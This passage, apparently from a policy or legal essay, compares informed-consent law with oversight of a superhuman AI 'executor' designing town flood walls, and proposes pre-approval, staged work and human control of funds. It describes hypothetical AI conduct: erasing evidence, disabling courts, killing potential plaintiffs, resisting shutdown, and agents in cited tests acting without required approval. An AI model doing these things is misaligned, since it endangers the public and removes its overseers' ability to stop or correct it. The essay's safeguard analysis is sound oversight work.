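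A resident who did sue would have trouble proving causation. Chester could have postponed her own operation, but no resident could have refused the walls by herself. The resident would have to show that, if the executor had told her about the plan, she would have moved, bought insurance or persuaded the town to change it.

Damages also cannot reverse a patient's paralysis, and most patients lose informed consent cases even under the patient standard. The system is tolerable partly because doctors usually injure people one at a time. The victim often survives to sue, an insurer can pay, and other doctors can learn from the result.

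An executor that acts on a much larger scale could cause more harm than anyone can pay for. Maree Whitaker received more than A$800,000 for the loss of her sight. If a million people suffered the same injury, their claims would exceed A$800 billion, which very few companies could pay. Once a company stands to lose everything it owns, the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful.

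An executor might also disable the court. If it ran the town's records, communications and power supply, it could erase evidence of what it had known or stop officials from enforcing an order against it. In the worst case, it could kill everyone who might have sued. The rule in *Canterbury* provides no remedy for hiding such a risk, because a claim arises only after the disaster, when nobody could bring it.

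Punishing the executor itself is unlikely to help. Kolt points out that AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Developers could try to build in such values, but an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Shutting down an agent that people depend on can also do harm, for example if the executor is running the flood gates during a storm.

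### Stopping the executor beforehand

One alternative to damages is to require approval before the executor acts. Medicine does this for research, which a review board must normally approve before anyone enrols. For the flood walls, the executor would publish a map of how deep the water would be in each district under each design, and construction could begin only after a public body had chosen a design. Nobody would have to suffer an injury before the plan was reviewed, and the executor would have to justify the plan instead of leaving residents to prove it wrong.

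The approving body would still depend on the executor's model of the river, which people may be unable to check if the executor is superhuman. But they could see from the maps that the cheapest design floods the poorest houses, and judge whether that was acceptable. A storm may also arrive during the hearings. The emergency rule from medicine suggests letting the executor put up temporary barriers while the town decides.

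A second safeguard is to have the executor work in stages that people can reverse. It could build one stretch of wall, watch how the river behaves, and correct the design. This works well for finding leaks and faulty pumps but poorly for learning about rare disasters, because a two-year trial would have only about a 1% chance of including the storm that floods Millside.

Early stages can also commit the town to later ones. Once the town had spent £30 million on walls that direct water towards Millside, it could hardly afford to start again, even if the executor had asked permission before every stage. Before construction begins, the town should therefore decide which district will flood.

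A rule could also require the executor to refer every irreversible choice, however confident it was of the answer, since people can correct a wrong guess about a reversible choice when they discover it. But almost every choice is somewhat irreversible, even where to drill a hole, so applying the rule literally would bring back the ten thousand questions. People would do better to list the serious cases in advance, such as choices that could kill someone, destroy homes, or prevent anyone from stopping the executor later. The executor should refer these choices to a body that represents the people at risk, because the mayor's answer alone would not be enough.

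Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the executor refers the design of the walls and nobody answers for three years, Millside may flood in the meantime. Each referral should therefore state the harm that delay could cause and a temporary measure that the executor will take if it gets no reply.

Some choices should not be open to approval at all. If the mayor can't consent to a flood on Millside's behalf, the mayor also can't give up the residents' right to challenge the plan in court. No principal should be able to authorise an executor to disable the courts or make itself impossible to stop.

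All of these safeguards fail if the executor ignores them. The agents in Liu's tests sometimes went ahead without the required approval, even when their limits were written down. Officials should therefore control the construction money and machinery, so that the executor cannot start work on its own. A superhuman executor might still find a way around these controls or persuade the officials to lift them. A town that doubted it could stop the executor would be safer having it only draw up the plans and having people do the construction.
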